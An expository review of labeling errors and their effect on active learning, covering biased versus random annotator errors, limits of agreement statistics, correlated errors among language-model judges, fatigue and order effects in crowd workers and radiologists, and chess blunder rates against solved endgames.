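Rehbein and Ruppenhofer (2011), in *Evaluating the Impact of Coder Errors on Active Learning*, compared random and biased errors on real text. They used 2,500 sentences containing the German verb *drohen* (to threaten), which has three senses. People can tell these senses apart easily (in a pilot, two annotators agreed on 99 per cent of 100 sentences), so the researchers could treat the existing labels as correct and add simulated errors in known amounts. They set aside 498 sentences for testing and put the other 2,002 in the pool.

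They corrupted the pool's labels at levels from 0 to 30 per cent. For random errors, they swapped labels while keeping the overall proportions of the three senses. For biased errors, they relabeled sentences with one of the two rarer senses as the most common one, "run risk", as an annotator might when in doubt.

The learner started with nine labeled sentences and requested one more label at a time. In margin sampling, it picks the sentence with the smallest margin, which is the gap between its classifier's probabilities for the two most likely senses. The table gives test accuracy after 500 added labels, averaged over five splits of the data.

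| Error level | Random choice | Margin sampling, random errors | Margin sampling, biased errors | Margin sampling, biased errors, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.763 | 0.795 | 0.795 | 0.787 |
| 8% | 0.736 | 0.782 | 0.770 | 0.787 |
| 12% | 0.741 | 0.771 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| 16% | 0.726 | 0.758 | 0.706 | 0.739 |
| 20% | 0.708 | 0.755 | 0.684 | 0.700 |
| 30% | 0.678 | 0.708 | 0.624 | 0.651 |

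Random errors lowered accuracy, but active learning kept its advantage over random choice even at an error rate of 30 per cent. With biased errors, it fell behind random choice somewhere between 12 and 16 per cent. At 20 per cent, active learning was 2.4 percentage points worse than random choice with biased errors and 4.7 points better with random errors. A second method, entropy sampling, did even worse with biased errors, scoring 0.651.

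Rehbein and Ruppenhofer do not specify which kind of error the randomly chosen sentences contained in these comparisons. If those errors were random, the 2.4 points combine two effects: biased labels harm any classifier trained on them, and they also lead the learner to ask about the wrong sentences. The shifted cut-off causes only the first kind of damage, and the reversed band causes mostly the second. Training a passive learner on the same biased labels would have separated the two effects.

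It is also unclear what the error levels are percentages of. They are described as percentages of the sentences with one sense, but one pool at the 10 per cent level had 173 wrong labels, nearly 9 per cent of all its sentences.

In that pool, the active learner requested 1,200 labels, including 93 of the 173 wrong ones. Random selection would have found about 104, so over the whole run the learner did not encounter bad labels unusually often. The bad labels may have done harm by changing which labels it requested next. A classifier that has learned to label one sense as "run risk" becomes confident about such sentences and stops requesting labels for them, just as binary search stopped querying scores between 0.26 and 0.50.

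### A filter for inconsistent labels

Rehbein and Ruppenhofer also tried to remove the bad labels during learning. After every ten new labels, their filter trains five classifiers on recombined features of the sentences labeled so far. It discards a new label if all five classifiers agree on a different sense, or if they are almost undecided between two senses.

In the pool with 173 errors, the filter discarded 116 labels, of which 41 were wrong and 75 were correct. It missed the other 52 wrong labels that the learner had requested. The rule about undecided classifiers removed 11 labels, all of them correct. At the 20 per cent level, filtering raised accuracy from 0.684 to 0.700, still below the 0.708 from random choice. The published conclusion is that filtered active learning does at least as well as random choice with up to 26 per cent errors, but after 500 labels this is true only up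 to 16 per cent.

The filter also depends on someone having thoroughly checked the first labels. It works by finding labels that conflict with the rest, so it could never detect a shifted cut-off, which produces labels that are consistent with each other.

In 2007, Schein and Ungar tested eight ways of choosing questions on data in which some categories were inherently hard to tell apart. According to Rehbein and Ruppenhofer, none of the eight did significantly better than random choice, and entropy and margin sampling did worse. They count this as evidence about bias because they assume that ambiguous categories lead annotators to biased decisions. But ambiguity could equally produce nearly random labels, which would also waste an active learner's questions, so this result isolates bias less well than their own experiment does. They also mention two studies of finer sense distinctions, from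 2004 and 2010, that failed to reproduce the usual benefit of active learning. Inconsistent annotation is one suspected cause.

### Why agreement does not reveal the bias

Researchers usually check labels by having two people label the same items and measuring their agreement with a statistic such as Cohen's κ. κ is 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree, and many computational linguists regard 0.8 as good enough. Two doctors who both use a cut-off of 0.55 have a κ of 1. The learner will also pass any test that uses fresh labels from either of them.

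Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, measured how misleading such a test can be. They generated 3,000 artificial items with known labels in five categories and simulated an annotator who made either random errors or one systematic error, overusing the rarest label. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the annotator's labels and tested it on the remaining 1,000 items against both the annotator's labels and the true ones. They repeated this for 200 levels of error and eight strengths of the relationship between features and labels.

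When the annotator's errors were random, the network was better than it appeared, because it ignored errors that had no pattern and was then marked wrong wherever the test labels were wrong. It could be worse than it appeared when the annotator overused a label, because it learned to overuse that label too and was marked correct where the test labels contained the same mistake. The level of agreement needed to rule out this inflated accuracy depends on the data. When the features predicted the labels very strongly, accuracy was inflated only below a κ of about 0.55. When the relationship was moderate or strong, the inflation began within the range of 0.67 to 0.8 that researchers in the field tolerate, and when it was weak, the inflation could occur above 0.8.

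Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking only at the items on which two annotators disagree and testing whether one annotator's labels predict the other's. A relationship means that at least one of them errs in a pattern, but the absence of one proves little. The test also misses any mistake the annotators share, because they agree on those items. *Beyond correlation* (2024), which examines how researchers compare automatic evaluators with people, makes the same point about agreement statistics in general, which correct for chance agreement but are not designed to detect consistent errors.

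### Labelers who use rules of thumb

A shifted cut-off or an overused label is a simplified bias. Psychologists have proposed more specific models of how people classify things quickly. In a fast-and-frugal tree, a person checks a few attributes in order and can stop after any of them. In tallying, the person counts how many attributes point towards one answer. *Active learning with human heuristics* (Ravichandran, Sudarsanam and colleagues, 2024) used both models as artificial labelers on 15 datasets, mostly medical, and compared the results with those from the correct labels.

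Performance was measured by the area under the learning curve, which is larger when a learner becomes accurate early. Random sampling scored about 81 per cent of the maximum with correct labels and 73 per cent with the artificial labelers. Entropy sampling added 1.6 percentage points with correct labels, but only 0.3 points with the artificial labelers. The bias therefore removed about four-fifths of the benefit of active learning, or 1.3 points, but the loss common to active and passive learning was much larger, at about 8 points.

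The errors clustered near the median values of the attributes the labeler relied on, where a crude split is most likely to differ from the true boundary. Ravichandran and colleagues designed a method that favors inputs unlike the rest, so that fewer questions fall near the medians. They report an improvement of 87 per cent over the best alternative, based on how much each method gained over random choice. Their method gained 0.6 percentage points and the alternative gained 0.3.

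In a follow-up, Ravichandran, Sudarsanam and colleagues (2025), in *A drop-out mechanism for active learning based on one-attribute heuristics*, tried to change the labels themselves by hiding information from the labeler. They suppose that she looks at only one of two attributes, whose values lie at distances *a* and *b* from their medians, and that the true boundary is a straight line through both medians. Their estimate of the chance of a wrong label is

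0.5 − arctan(min(*a*, *b*)/max(*a*, *b*))/90,

with the angle in degrees. If a loan applicant is 2 units from the median on income and 10 units on credit score, the estimate is 0.37. Above 0.3, the method marks the attribute closer to its median, here income, as a candidate for hiding, and it hides at most two attributes per question.

On ten datasets, hiding attributes raised the average area under the learning curve by 1.2 per cent for entropy sampling (p = 0.008) and 0.9 per cent for a second method. The claimed improvement of at least 70 per cent is again measured relative to a small gain over random choice.

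One of the artificial labelers in this follow-up compares a single attribute with its median. The learner, a logistic regression, can reproduce that rule exactly, so this labeler's bias is like the shifted cut-off. The labeler has zero noise, and a learner with unlimited labels will reproduce its mistakes. The trees and the tallies are more like the reversed band, because they generally produce boundaries that logistic regression can't match.

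Neither study included human participants. When the most useful attribute is unavailable, the artificial labeler uses the next most useful one, whereas a doctor missing a test result may guess or refuse to answer.

### Measuring shared errors against an outside truth

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give a formula that shows why labels alone can't settle how common shared mistakes are. They write annotator *i*'s label for item *j* on occasion *t* as

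Y = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt.

Here μ_j is the true value, β_j an error caused by the item, ρ_i the annotator's stable tendency, and σ_ijt a slip on that occasion. Averaging over occasions removes the slips, and averaging over many annotators with differing tendencies removes the tendencies. But μ_j and β_j both depend only on the item, so the average converges to their sum. More labels can't separate the two, so researchers need some other source of truth.

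*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes two cases in which most people made the same mistake. Most people asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania said yes, although the capital is Harrisburg, and they were about as confident as those who said no. In the second case, art professionals estimated the prices of 90 twentieth-century artworks. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30 per cent chance of placing it above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10 per cent of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare and so leaned towards a low price, and a majority vote counts this shared knowledge again for every voter.

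These results prove that majorities can be consistently wrong, but they do not show how often. Scientific American's *Hive Mind* reported that some trivia questions in the same research were deliberately chosen because most people would get them wrong.

In *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, general pathologists who examined skin samples misclassified 6.5 per cent of benign lesions, 66.2 per cent of early invasive melanomas and 79.3 per cent of moderately dysplastic nevi, a type of abnormal mole. If readings of these moles are right only 20.7 per cent of the time on average, at most 41 per cent of the moles can be read correctly half the time or more, so most pathologists would disagree with the reference diagnosis on at least 59 per cent of them. Pathologists with specialist training in skin disease misclassified 69.3 per cent of these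 moles. The reference diagnosis was a consensus of experts and was not based on the patient's later health, so part of the gap may reflect different conventions about the boundaries between categories.

In cancer screening, radiologists' readings can be checked against tissue analysis, which is closer to an independent truth. *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* examined 729 cases in which tissue analysis had confirmed a cancer and two radiologists had each reported an earlier mammogram as normal.

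In *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, two experienced radiologists reviewed the earlier images and counted a cancer as missed if it had been visible but nobody had acted on it. In other cases, the signs had been too slight to act on, or the radiologists found none even with hindsight. The missed cancers are shared errors in the strict sense, but the researchers selected cases that both original readers had passed, so the collection can't show how often a second reader repeats the first one's mistake.

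Some of these errors are predictable from the image. *Using Radiomics-Based Machine Learning to Create Targeted Test Sets*, a feasibility study with two groups of radiologists, used image features to predict which mammograms most readers in a group would get wrong. If a program can learn which images readers get wrong, a learner trained on their labels can also learn to make the same errors.

Other evidence suggests that much human error is not shared. In *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions*, experts were significantly more accurate than individual non-experts, but groups of eight non-experts matched the average expert. If the non-experts had all made the same mistakes, pooling their judgments could not have helped so much.

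### Language models as annotators

Many projects now use language models to label data or grade answers, often combining several in the hope that their errors will cancel out. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether they do, using multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models answering 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from random choice among the wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

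Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others to anyone. Mistakes in the answer key would also raise the measured agreement on wrong answers, particularly among accurate models, which would all be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer.

If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of φ, the judges provide about as much information as *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ) independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models, making them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten models, equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and a stronger correlation among the most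 accurate models. In up to 28 per cent of their comparisons between two systems, a significant difference disappeared once they allowed for shared errors.

Adding judges hardly helps, because the formula caps the effective number of independent judges at 1/φ. At a correlation of φ = 0.39, even a thousand models would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

The CIFAR-10N error rates imply that the correlation between two human workers' errors is between 0.06 and 0.25. This is lower than the correlation for the nine models and may be lower than that for the ten. The comparison is rough, because the tasks differ and hurried workers make many careless errors, which lower the correlation. More careful workers would make fewer errors and might share a larger proportion of them.

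Using a different kind of model may not remove the correlation between errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper kind of automated grader, and found that the two agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Possible causes include shared training, an overly literal reading of the grading instructions, a tendency to avoid top grades, conventions that the human raters never wrote down, and disagreement among those raters. The data don't show which of these were responsible, so some of the errors the models appear to share may be failures to reproduce a habit of the human raters.

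## Do fatigue, order and the choice of questions change the answers?

The doctor who reverses her answers for scores between 0.20 and 0.26 does so at any time of day. Her bias is harmful, but it fits the usual model, in which the chance of each answer depends only on the input. The model leaves out three other possible influences: how long she has been working, which patients she has just seen, and the fact that a program picked this patient for her. Chew and colleagues call slips with such causes situational noise. In their example, an annotator marks the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth as true on one occasion and false on another. Fatigue, distraction and hunger can all cause such slips. Their harm depends mainly on whether they favor one answer.

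### Drift that costs labels and drift that moves the boundary

A doctor might err on 5 per cent of patients in the morning and 25 per cent in the evening, equally often in both directions. Her majority answer never changes, so Massart's condition still holds, with β = 0.25 instead of 0.05. The factor 1/(1 − 2β)² rises from about 1.2 to 4. To learn a threshold to within ε = 0.01, a learner that allows for her evening error rate needs about 27 labels instead of 8. A learner becomes unreliable only if it estimates β from her morning answers and then relies on too small a majority in the evening.

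A tired doctor may instead skip some examinations and call those patients healthy. If she would normally recognize an obviously ill patient 95 per cent of the time, her majority answer on that patient stays correct until she skips about 47 per cent of examinations. For borderline ill patients, her majority answer becomes wrong at much lower skip rates. With the smooth accuracy curve used earlier (σ = 0.1, scores spread evenly from −1 to 1, no other lapses), if she skips a share d of patients, her answers split evenly at the score x where (1 − d)Φ(x/σ) = 1/2. At d = 0.2, this point lies 0.03 above her usual cut-off, and her majority answer is wrong for 1.6 per cent of patients. At d = 0.4, the figures are 0.10 and 4.8 per cent.

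The order in which an active learner asks its questions can make this worse. Suppose d rises steadily from 0 to 0.4 during a session. A passive learner receives labels for borderline patients throughout the session, so it fits her average behavior, d = 0.2, and misclassifies about 1.6 per cent of patients. An active learner starts with easy questions and asks most of its borderline ones at the end, when d is close to 0.4, so its error can approach 4.8 per cent.

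### Why regression methods are more exposed

SAGE and the linear methods estimate the labeler's probabilities as well as her majority answers, and assume that one fixed function of the input describes those probabilities. Even symmetric drift breaks this assumption and can make the resulting predictions wrong.

Suppose the doctor's value of 2η(x) − 1 is 0.6 times the units of symptom A minus 0.5 times the units of symptom B, which is evidence against the disease. In the morning, the learner asks about patients with only symptom A and correctly estimates A's weight as 0.6. When it later asks about patients with only symptom B, the doctor is tired and her margin has halved, so it estimates B's weight as −0.25. Then a patient arrives with 0.5 units of A and 0.8 units of B. The doctor's value for this patient is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 when she is alert and −0.05 when she is tired, so her majority answer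 is −1 either way. The learner's estimate is 0.3 − 0.2 = +0.1, so it predicts +1, and it stops asking about such patients once its calculated uncertainty falls below 0.1.

A method that only compares how often rules disagree with the labels would still have treated this patient's label as uncertain, because rules that fit all the answers so far disagree about this patient. Asking in random order would also have prevented the mistake, because tiredness would then have shrunk both weights by the same proportion without changing the sign of the estimate. But a learner that keeps moving to the inputs it knows least about will usually ask about different kinds of input at different times.

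### Crowd workers over several months

Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, looked for drift in more than eight million answers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about images, or checked other workers' questions and answers. The table covers workers who completed at least 100 tasks.

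| Task | Workers | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

The typical worker in these groups spent 6 to 23 hours on the tasks. Accuracy hardly changed, although the checkers became about 25 per cent faster. A worker's average accuracy on their first five question-writing tasks predicted their accuracy on the last tenth of their tasks to within 3.4 percentage points on average.

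Hata and colleagues measured accuracy against the majority vote of other workers, which would miss a drift that everyone shared. To check for this, they sent 15,000 items to new workers six months later, and the new majorities matched the old ones 99.3 per cent of the time.

The comparison has two other limits that are harder to remove. It runs from a worker's first task to the last, so it would mostly miss workers who tire every evening and recover by morning. Workers could also leave whenever they liked. In an experiment with 1,134 new workers, Hata and colleagues accepted work only above a score of either 70 or 96 per cent on questions with known answers, and showed half the workers their scores. Average accuracy was between 93 and 95 per cent in all four groups, so workers did not slacken when the standard was low. But of the 267 who faced the high standard and could see their scores,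 200 stopped working once they fell below it. Average accuracy among long-term workers may therefore be stable partly because others left early.

In *Annotation Time Stamps*, Tomanek and Hahn found similar stability in two linguistics students, who could not drop out so easily. The students marked names of people, places and organizations in 3,113 sentences, split into 31 blocks, with no breaks within a block. Their agreement with the official labels varied between κ = 0.89 and κ = 0.98 and showed no trend. Both did worse on the same blocks, which suggests that the sentences caused the variation. But Tomanek and Hahn had told them not to work too long at a stretch, so these results apply to rested annotators.

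### Radiologists at the end of a shift

Radiologists often have to read images when they are tired. *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) reviews several experiments that compared rested and tired readers on test images.

| Readers and task | Rested | Tired | When tired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 radiologists and residents, bone fractures | 0.885 | 0.852 | After a day's work |
| 22 residents, lung nodules | 79% | 75% | After a day's work |
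| 22 experienced radiologists, lung nodules | No significant difference | | After a day's work |
| 20 tired and 20 rested radiologists, major fractures | 0.944 | 0.945 | After 8 hours' work |
| 12 radiologists and residents, bone images | 0.926 | 0.806 | After a night shift |

Both sets of fracture scores measure the chance that a reader rates a random abnormal case as more suspicious than a random normal one. The scores fell slightly after a day's work and considerably more after a night shift, though only 12 people took part in that experiment.

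Errors in real hospitals also rise late in long shifts, but from a low rate. In one comparison that Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe, ten residents made major errors in 2 per cent of their reports from the last two hours of shifts longer than ten hours, and in 1 per cent of their earlier reports. Another review, *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, gives major discrepancy rates of 0.15 per cent by day and 0.23 per cent overnight for two kinds of scan. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* found slightly fewer corrections at night, but the difference was not significant. The night staff there had fewer reports to write per hour and compulsory rest before and after each shift.

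For a learner, an increase in the error rate β from 1 to 2 per cent is negligible if the additional errors go equally often in both directions, because it raises 1/(1 − 2β)² only from 1.04 to 1.09.

*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomized trial that included over a million women in the English breast screening program, where two readers examine each mammogram in batches of about 35. In half of the pairs, both readers went through the batch in the same order, so any loss of vigilance would affect both readers on the same late cases. In the other half, one reader went through the batch in reverse. The two arrangements detected cancer about equally often (odds ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.06).

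That comparison is less sensitive than the size of the trial suggests. If each reader's miss rate rose from 20 to 40 per cent over a batch, reversing one reader's order would raise the share of cancers caught only from about 90.7 to 91.3 per cent, a difference well inside the confidence interval. This assumes that the readers miss cancers independently and that a cancer counts as caught if either reader spots it. The readers' own records provide better evidence. According to NIHR's *Accuracy of staff who read mammograms doesn't decline over time*, readers recalled fewer women for further tests as a batch went on, but the cancer detection rate did not change.

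The readers' answers therefore drifted towards "normal". In this case, this made the labels more accurate because it removed false alarms. A learner that assumed a fixed η(x) would still have modeled the readers incorrectly.

### Leaning towards one answer

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, found that 908 people who labeled tweets in batches of 50 drifted toward answering "no". By the end of a batch, an annotator was 2.8 percentage points less likely to call a tweet hateful than at the start, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive. Annotators called about 31 per cent of the first tweets hateful and 59 per cent offensive, so both declines are consistent with answering "no" without reading on 8 or 9 per cent of the last tweets. If the doctor with σ = 0.1 gave a default answer 9 per cent of the time, her cut-off would move by about 0.01 and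 her majority answer would be wrong for 0.6 per cent of patients.

The evidence is weaker than the published significance levels imply. The standard errors are about what 44,550 independent labels would produce, but about 15 people labeled each tweet, all at the same position in its batch. A chance surplus of nasty tweets near the start of batches would therefore look like a drift in people's answers. If two people's answers on the same tweet had a correlation of 0.4, the standard errors would be about 2.6 times as large, and only the trend for "offensive" would remain significant. Beck and colleagues mention a failure of randomization as a possible cause of the trends, and they can't distinguish fatigue from a change in what annotators regard as offensive.

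Such a change can also happen between one day's labeling and another's. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* had people mark annoying uses of a phrase in research papers. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels on recent papers rose from 5.6 to 10.0 per cent between two batches labeled on different days. The rate was flat within each batch, where fatigue would have changed it.

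Results were worse in a longer campaign, described in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), in which three students labeled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Agreement fell from κ = 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The tweets themselves probably didn't cause the drop, since agreement hardly varied with their length or with how clearly a program identified the language. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9, which Abdulmumin and colleagues take as a sign that two of the students were labeling with little thought.

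The run lengths are weak evidence for that. With the dataset's overall mix of labels, random order alone would produce runs averaging about 1.6 labels. A modest shift towards one label would lengthen them, whether the annotator was inattentive or had changed her mind about where "neutral" ends.

Agreement was also 0.98 on tweets that all three students had labeled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 on tweets labeled more than a day apart. The delay itself can't change anyone's answer, so the gap must have another cause. One possibility is deadlines and tests, which coincided with the late batches that the students spread over more days. Another is that students who labeled the early batches at the same time were sitting together and sometimes conferred, although the labeling tool didn't show them each other's answers. In that case the early agreement was too high, and the true decline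 was smaller.

### The influence of the previous item

Drift builds up over hours or days, but an answer can also depend on the item just before it. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) tested whether a worker's previous answer helped to predict the next one after controlling for the correct answer. They found that it did, with some answers shifted toward the previous one and others away from it.

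In two tasks with yes-or-no answers, workers tended to give the opposite of their previous answer. This could be the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a "true" is due after a "false", or workers may have judged each item by contrast with the last one. The effect was largest when workers judged which of two events happened first. Among the reasonably accurate workers, a previous "true" multiplied the odds of another "true" by about 0.57. An item that would be marked "true" 50 per cent of the time after a "false" would be marked "true" only 36 per cent of the time after a "true". For an item at 95 per cent, the rate would fall only to about 92 per cent. The effect therefore matters far more for the borderline items that an active learner tends to select.

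When workers scored translations on a sliding scale, the effect reversed, and a good translation raised the next one's score. For good workers, an increase of one standard deviation in the previous score added 0.03 standard deviations to the next. The effect fell from 0.044 in the first third of each set of 100 sentences to 0.015 in the last third, presumably as workers settled on how to use the scale.

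Averaging did not remove the order effect, because all workers saw the sentences in the same order. Translations that followed a high-scoring one scored higher than those that followed a low-scoring one, by 0.18 standard deviations with one worker's scores and by 0.12 with the average of 15 workers' scores. Sentence quality may explain part of that difference, since the comparison doesn't adjust for it, and the coefficient of 0.03 implies a difference of only about 0.07. Still, an order effect common to all workers acts like a shared bias on particular items, and collecting more labels doesn't remove it.

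The order in which annotators see texts can affect their labels. One annotator for the *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported giving lower subjectivity scores after a run of highly subjective texts. Pandey and colleagues, who ran crowdsourcing experiments on social media posts about disasters, attribute some labeling errors to the order of the posts and to what annotators forget between them.

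The usual defense against order effects is to shuffle the items, which makes the effects more like random noise. Selective sampling loses this protection because the learner's next question depends on the last answer.

### Asking the same person twice

If fatigue or order affects answers, annotators should sometimes contradict themselves, but few researchers check whether they do. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with their own earlier labels.

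They then had 16 crowd workers label 50 items in each of four tasks and label them again two weeks later. The workers repeated their answer 74.2 per cent of the time, with little variation between people. The rate ranged from 69.2 per cent for sentiment to 80.5 per cent for deciding whether a word refers to something. An earlier group of annotators had disagreed on every item, so ordinary items would give higher figures.

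Unlike a crowd's votes, these rates concern one person's η(x), so they can be used to estimate that person's margin. If someone's two answers to the same yes-or-no question are independent and the margin is m, they match with probability (1 + m²)/2. When deciding whether a text was offensive, workers matched themselves 74.4 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a margin of 0.70 and a 15 per cent chance of departing from one's own majority answer. A labeler with that margin easily satisfies Massart's condition.

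But nearly the same rate would result if workers were certain about half the items and tossed a coin on the rest, which violates both margin conditions. The spread between items helps to choose. With 16 workers, self-agreement should vary by about 11 percentage points from item to item if all the margins are equal, and by about 27 if half are 1 and half are 0. The actual figure was 15, so the truth seems closer to the first case. (Different workers may have been undecided about different items, however, and this would keep the spread small in either case.)

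Two different workers gave the same answer on offensiveness 68.3 per cent of the time, only six points less often than workers agreed with themselves. Most of the apparent disagreement between workers on these items could therefore come from individual workers being inconsistent. Abercrombie and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which self-agreement fell as the interval between answers grew, from minutes to days in one and from a week to a month in the other. Workers are probably consistent over short intervals partly because they remember their earlier answers, so repeating a question in the same session yields less new information than the theory assumes.

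Consistency varies widely in other repeat tests and seems to depend heavily on how well the task is defined. The two annotators of irritating phrases kept 61 and 67 of 80 labels. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people who compared pairs of texts changed their ratings by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale when they saw the same pair in reverse order. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) reports the highest consistency. Its expert, who analyzed the grammar of medieval Latin documents, made the same decision about repeated phrases at least 99 per cent of the time, weeks or months apart. However, the phrases were formulaic, and the expert was correcting a program's proposals, which may also have been repeated.

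### Are the chosen items harder?

An active learner could receive worse answers because it picks difficult items. Hachey, Alex and Becker tested this in *Investigating the Effects of Selective Sampling on the Annotation Task* with two doctoral students in astrophysics, who marked the names of instruments, celestial objects and spectral features in abstracts of astronomy papers. Both students labeled the same 1,000 randomly chosen sentences. Hachey and colleagues then ranked the sentences by the priority an active learner would have given each one.

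The learner consisted of two classifiers that used different features of the text, and it favored sentences on which they disagreed. Hachey and colleagues tried three measures of disagreement. Two were the average and the maximum, over the words of a sentence, of the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The third, the F-complement, compares the names that the two classifiers marked. The table shows how each measure correlated with the students' agreement and with their time per word. The figures in brackets exclude sentences in which neither student found a name.

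| Selection measure | Correlation with agreement | Correlation with time per word |
|---|---|---|
| Average KL divergence | −0.090 (−0.042) | 0.157 (0.216) |
| Maximum KL divergence | −0.145 (−0.092) | −0.009 (−0.007) |
| F-complement | −0.143 (−0.101) | 0.082 (0.106) |

The students agreed less on the sentences a learner would choose, whichever measure it used, but the relationship is weak. The strongest correlation accounts for only 2 per cent of the variation in agreement, and with 1,000 sentences, chance can easily produce a correlation of 0.05. Average KL divergence picks sentences that take longer to label and cause slightly more disagreement, while the maximum picks sentences that cause more disagreement but take no extra time. A project that pays by the hour could therefore reasonably prefer the maximum, and one that mainly needs accuracy could prefer the average.

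Nearly all the students' disagreements were about where a name begins or ends, not what kind of thing it refers to. Such boundary disagreements made up 95 per cent of the total in the full set and 97 per cent in the 100 sentences with the highest average divergence.

Longer labeling times reduce the savings from active learning but need not remove them. Tomanek and Hahn recorded how long each sentence took to label and simulated a learner that chose the sentences it was least certain about. It reached the same accuracy as random choice with 46 per cent fewer words but only 33 per cent less time, because each word took about a quarter longer to label.

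### A diet of hard items

Neither study can show whether a long run of hard items makes people less accurate on each one. The annotators labeled randomly chosen or shuffled sentences, and the researchers simulated the selection afterwards. Item difficulty therefore explains all of the differences they found. To detect a further effect, researchers would have to give the same items to two comparable groups of annotators, mixed with random items for one group and with items chosen by a learner for the other.

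Hachey and colleagues also ran a live experiment, in which the students labeled batches of 50 sentences chosen by average KL divergence. The classifier reached a given accuracy after about 24,000 words, compared with 39,000 for random sentences. In that project, any harm from having the students label selected sentences was too small to cancel the reduction in labeling.

People searching images for something miss it more often when it is rare. This well-established prevalence effect is a reason, separate from fatigue, to expect the choice of questions to change the answers. Wolfe and colleagues reported it for visual search in 2005, and Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe it in radiologists, who detect a smaller share of abnormalities in test sets that contain few of them. A likely cause is what the radiologist expects before looking at the case.

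In a simple model, the share of abnormal images changes a reader's answers without any loss of attention. Suppose the evidence of disease in an image is a number with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 for normal images and 2 for abnormal ones. If a share p of images is abnormal, a reader makes the fewest errors by answering "abnormal" whenever the evidence exceeds 1 + ln((1 − p)/p)/2.

| Share of abnormal images | Cut-off | Abnormal images caught | False alarms among normal images |
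|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 46% | 2% |

This reader calls an image with evidence of 1.5 "abnormal" in the first setting and "normal" in the second. Her answer depends on the mix of cases around it, so η(x) is not a function of the image alone.

An active learner changes the mix of positive and negative cases that the labeler sees. If positive cases are rare, random inputs are mostly negative, while inputs close to the boundary may be positive about half the time. The labeler then becomes more willing to answer +1, and the learner learns the cut-off she uses on the selected cases, which may differ from the one she uses in her ordinary work. This could be an improvement where a missed case is worse than a false alarm.

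Taylor-Phillips and Stinton expect that if a program removes the straightforward normal scans before a radiologist sees them, the remaining cases will be harder, which may increase fatigue, but a larger share will be abnormal, which should help the radiologist spot abnormalities. They also cite evidence that radiologists behave differently on test sets enriched with abnormal cases than in the clinic.

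## How do people err when they demonstrate actions or compare outcomes?

A wrong action changes the situation in which the demonstrator has to act next, whereas a wrong label doesn't change which patient comes next. For example, a driver who turns too late ends up at the edge of her lane, where she has less practice. Her errors can therefore cluster, even if she stays attentive.

Several actions may also be equally good. If a driver passes a parked obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, her margin is 0, but she makes no mistakes. A learner can safely copy either action, but averaging the two would steer it into the obstacle. Researchers can't separate errors from harmless variation without knowing which actions are wrong, and nobody knows this for most tasks.

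### Chess moves scored against solved endgames

Chess positions with six or fewer pieces are an exception, because computers have worked out the result of perfect play from each. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used these solutions to score 24.6 million moves by amateurs on an online server and 880,000 by top tournament players. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss. All other moves counted as correct, so choosing between two equally good moves was never an error.

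They measured a position's difficulty by the share *b* of legal moves that are blunders. A simple formula fits the results fairly well. If a player is *c* times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, the chance of a blunder is *b*/(*c* − (*c* − 1)*b*). The best fit for *c* is about 15 for amateurs and 100 for top players, which gives these rates:

| Share of moves that are blunders | Amateurs | Top players |
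|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 37.5% | 8.3% |

Difficulty can outweigh a very large difference in skill. In the actual games, elite players in the 90 per cent positions blundered more often than weak amateurs in the 30 per cent positions.

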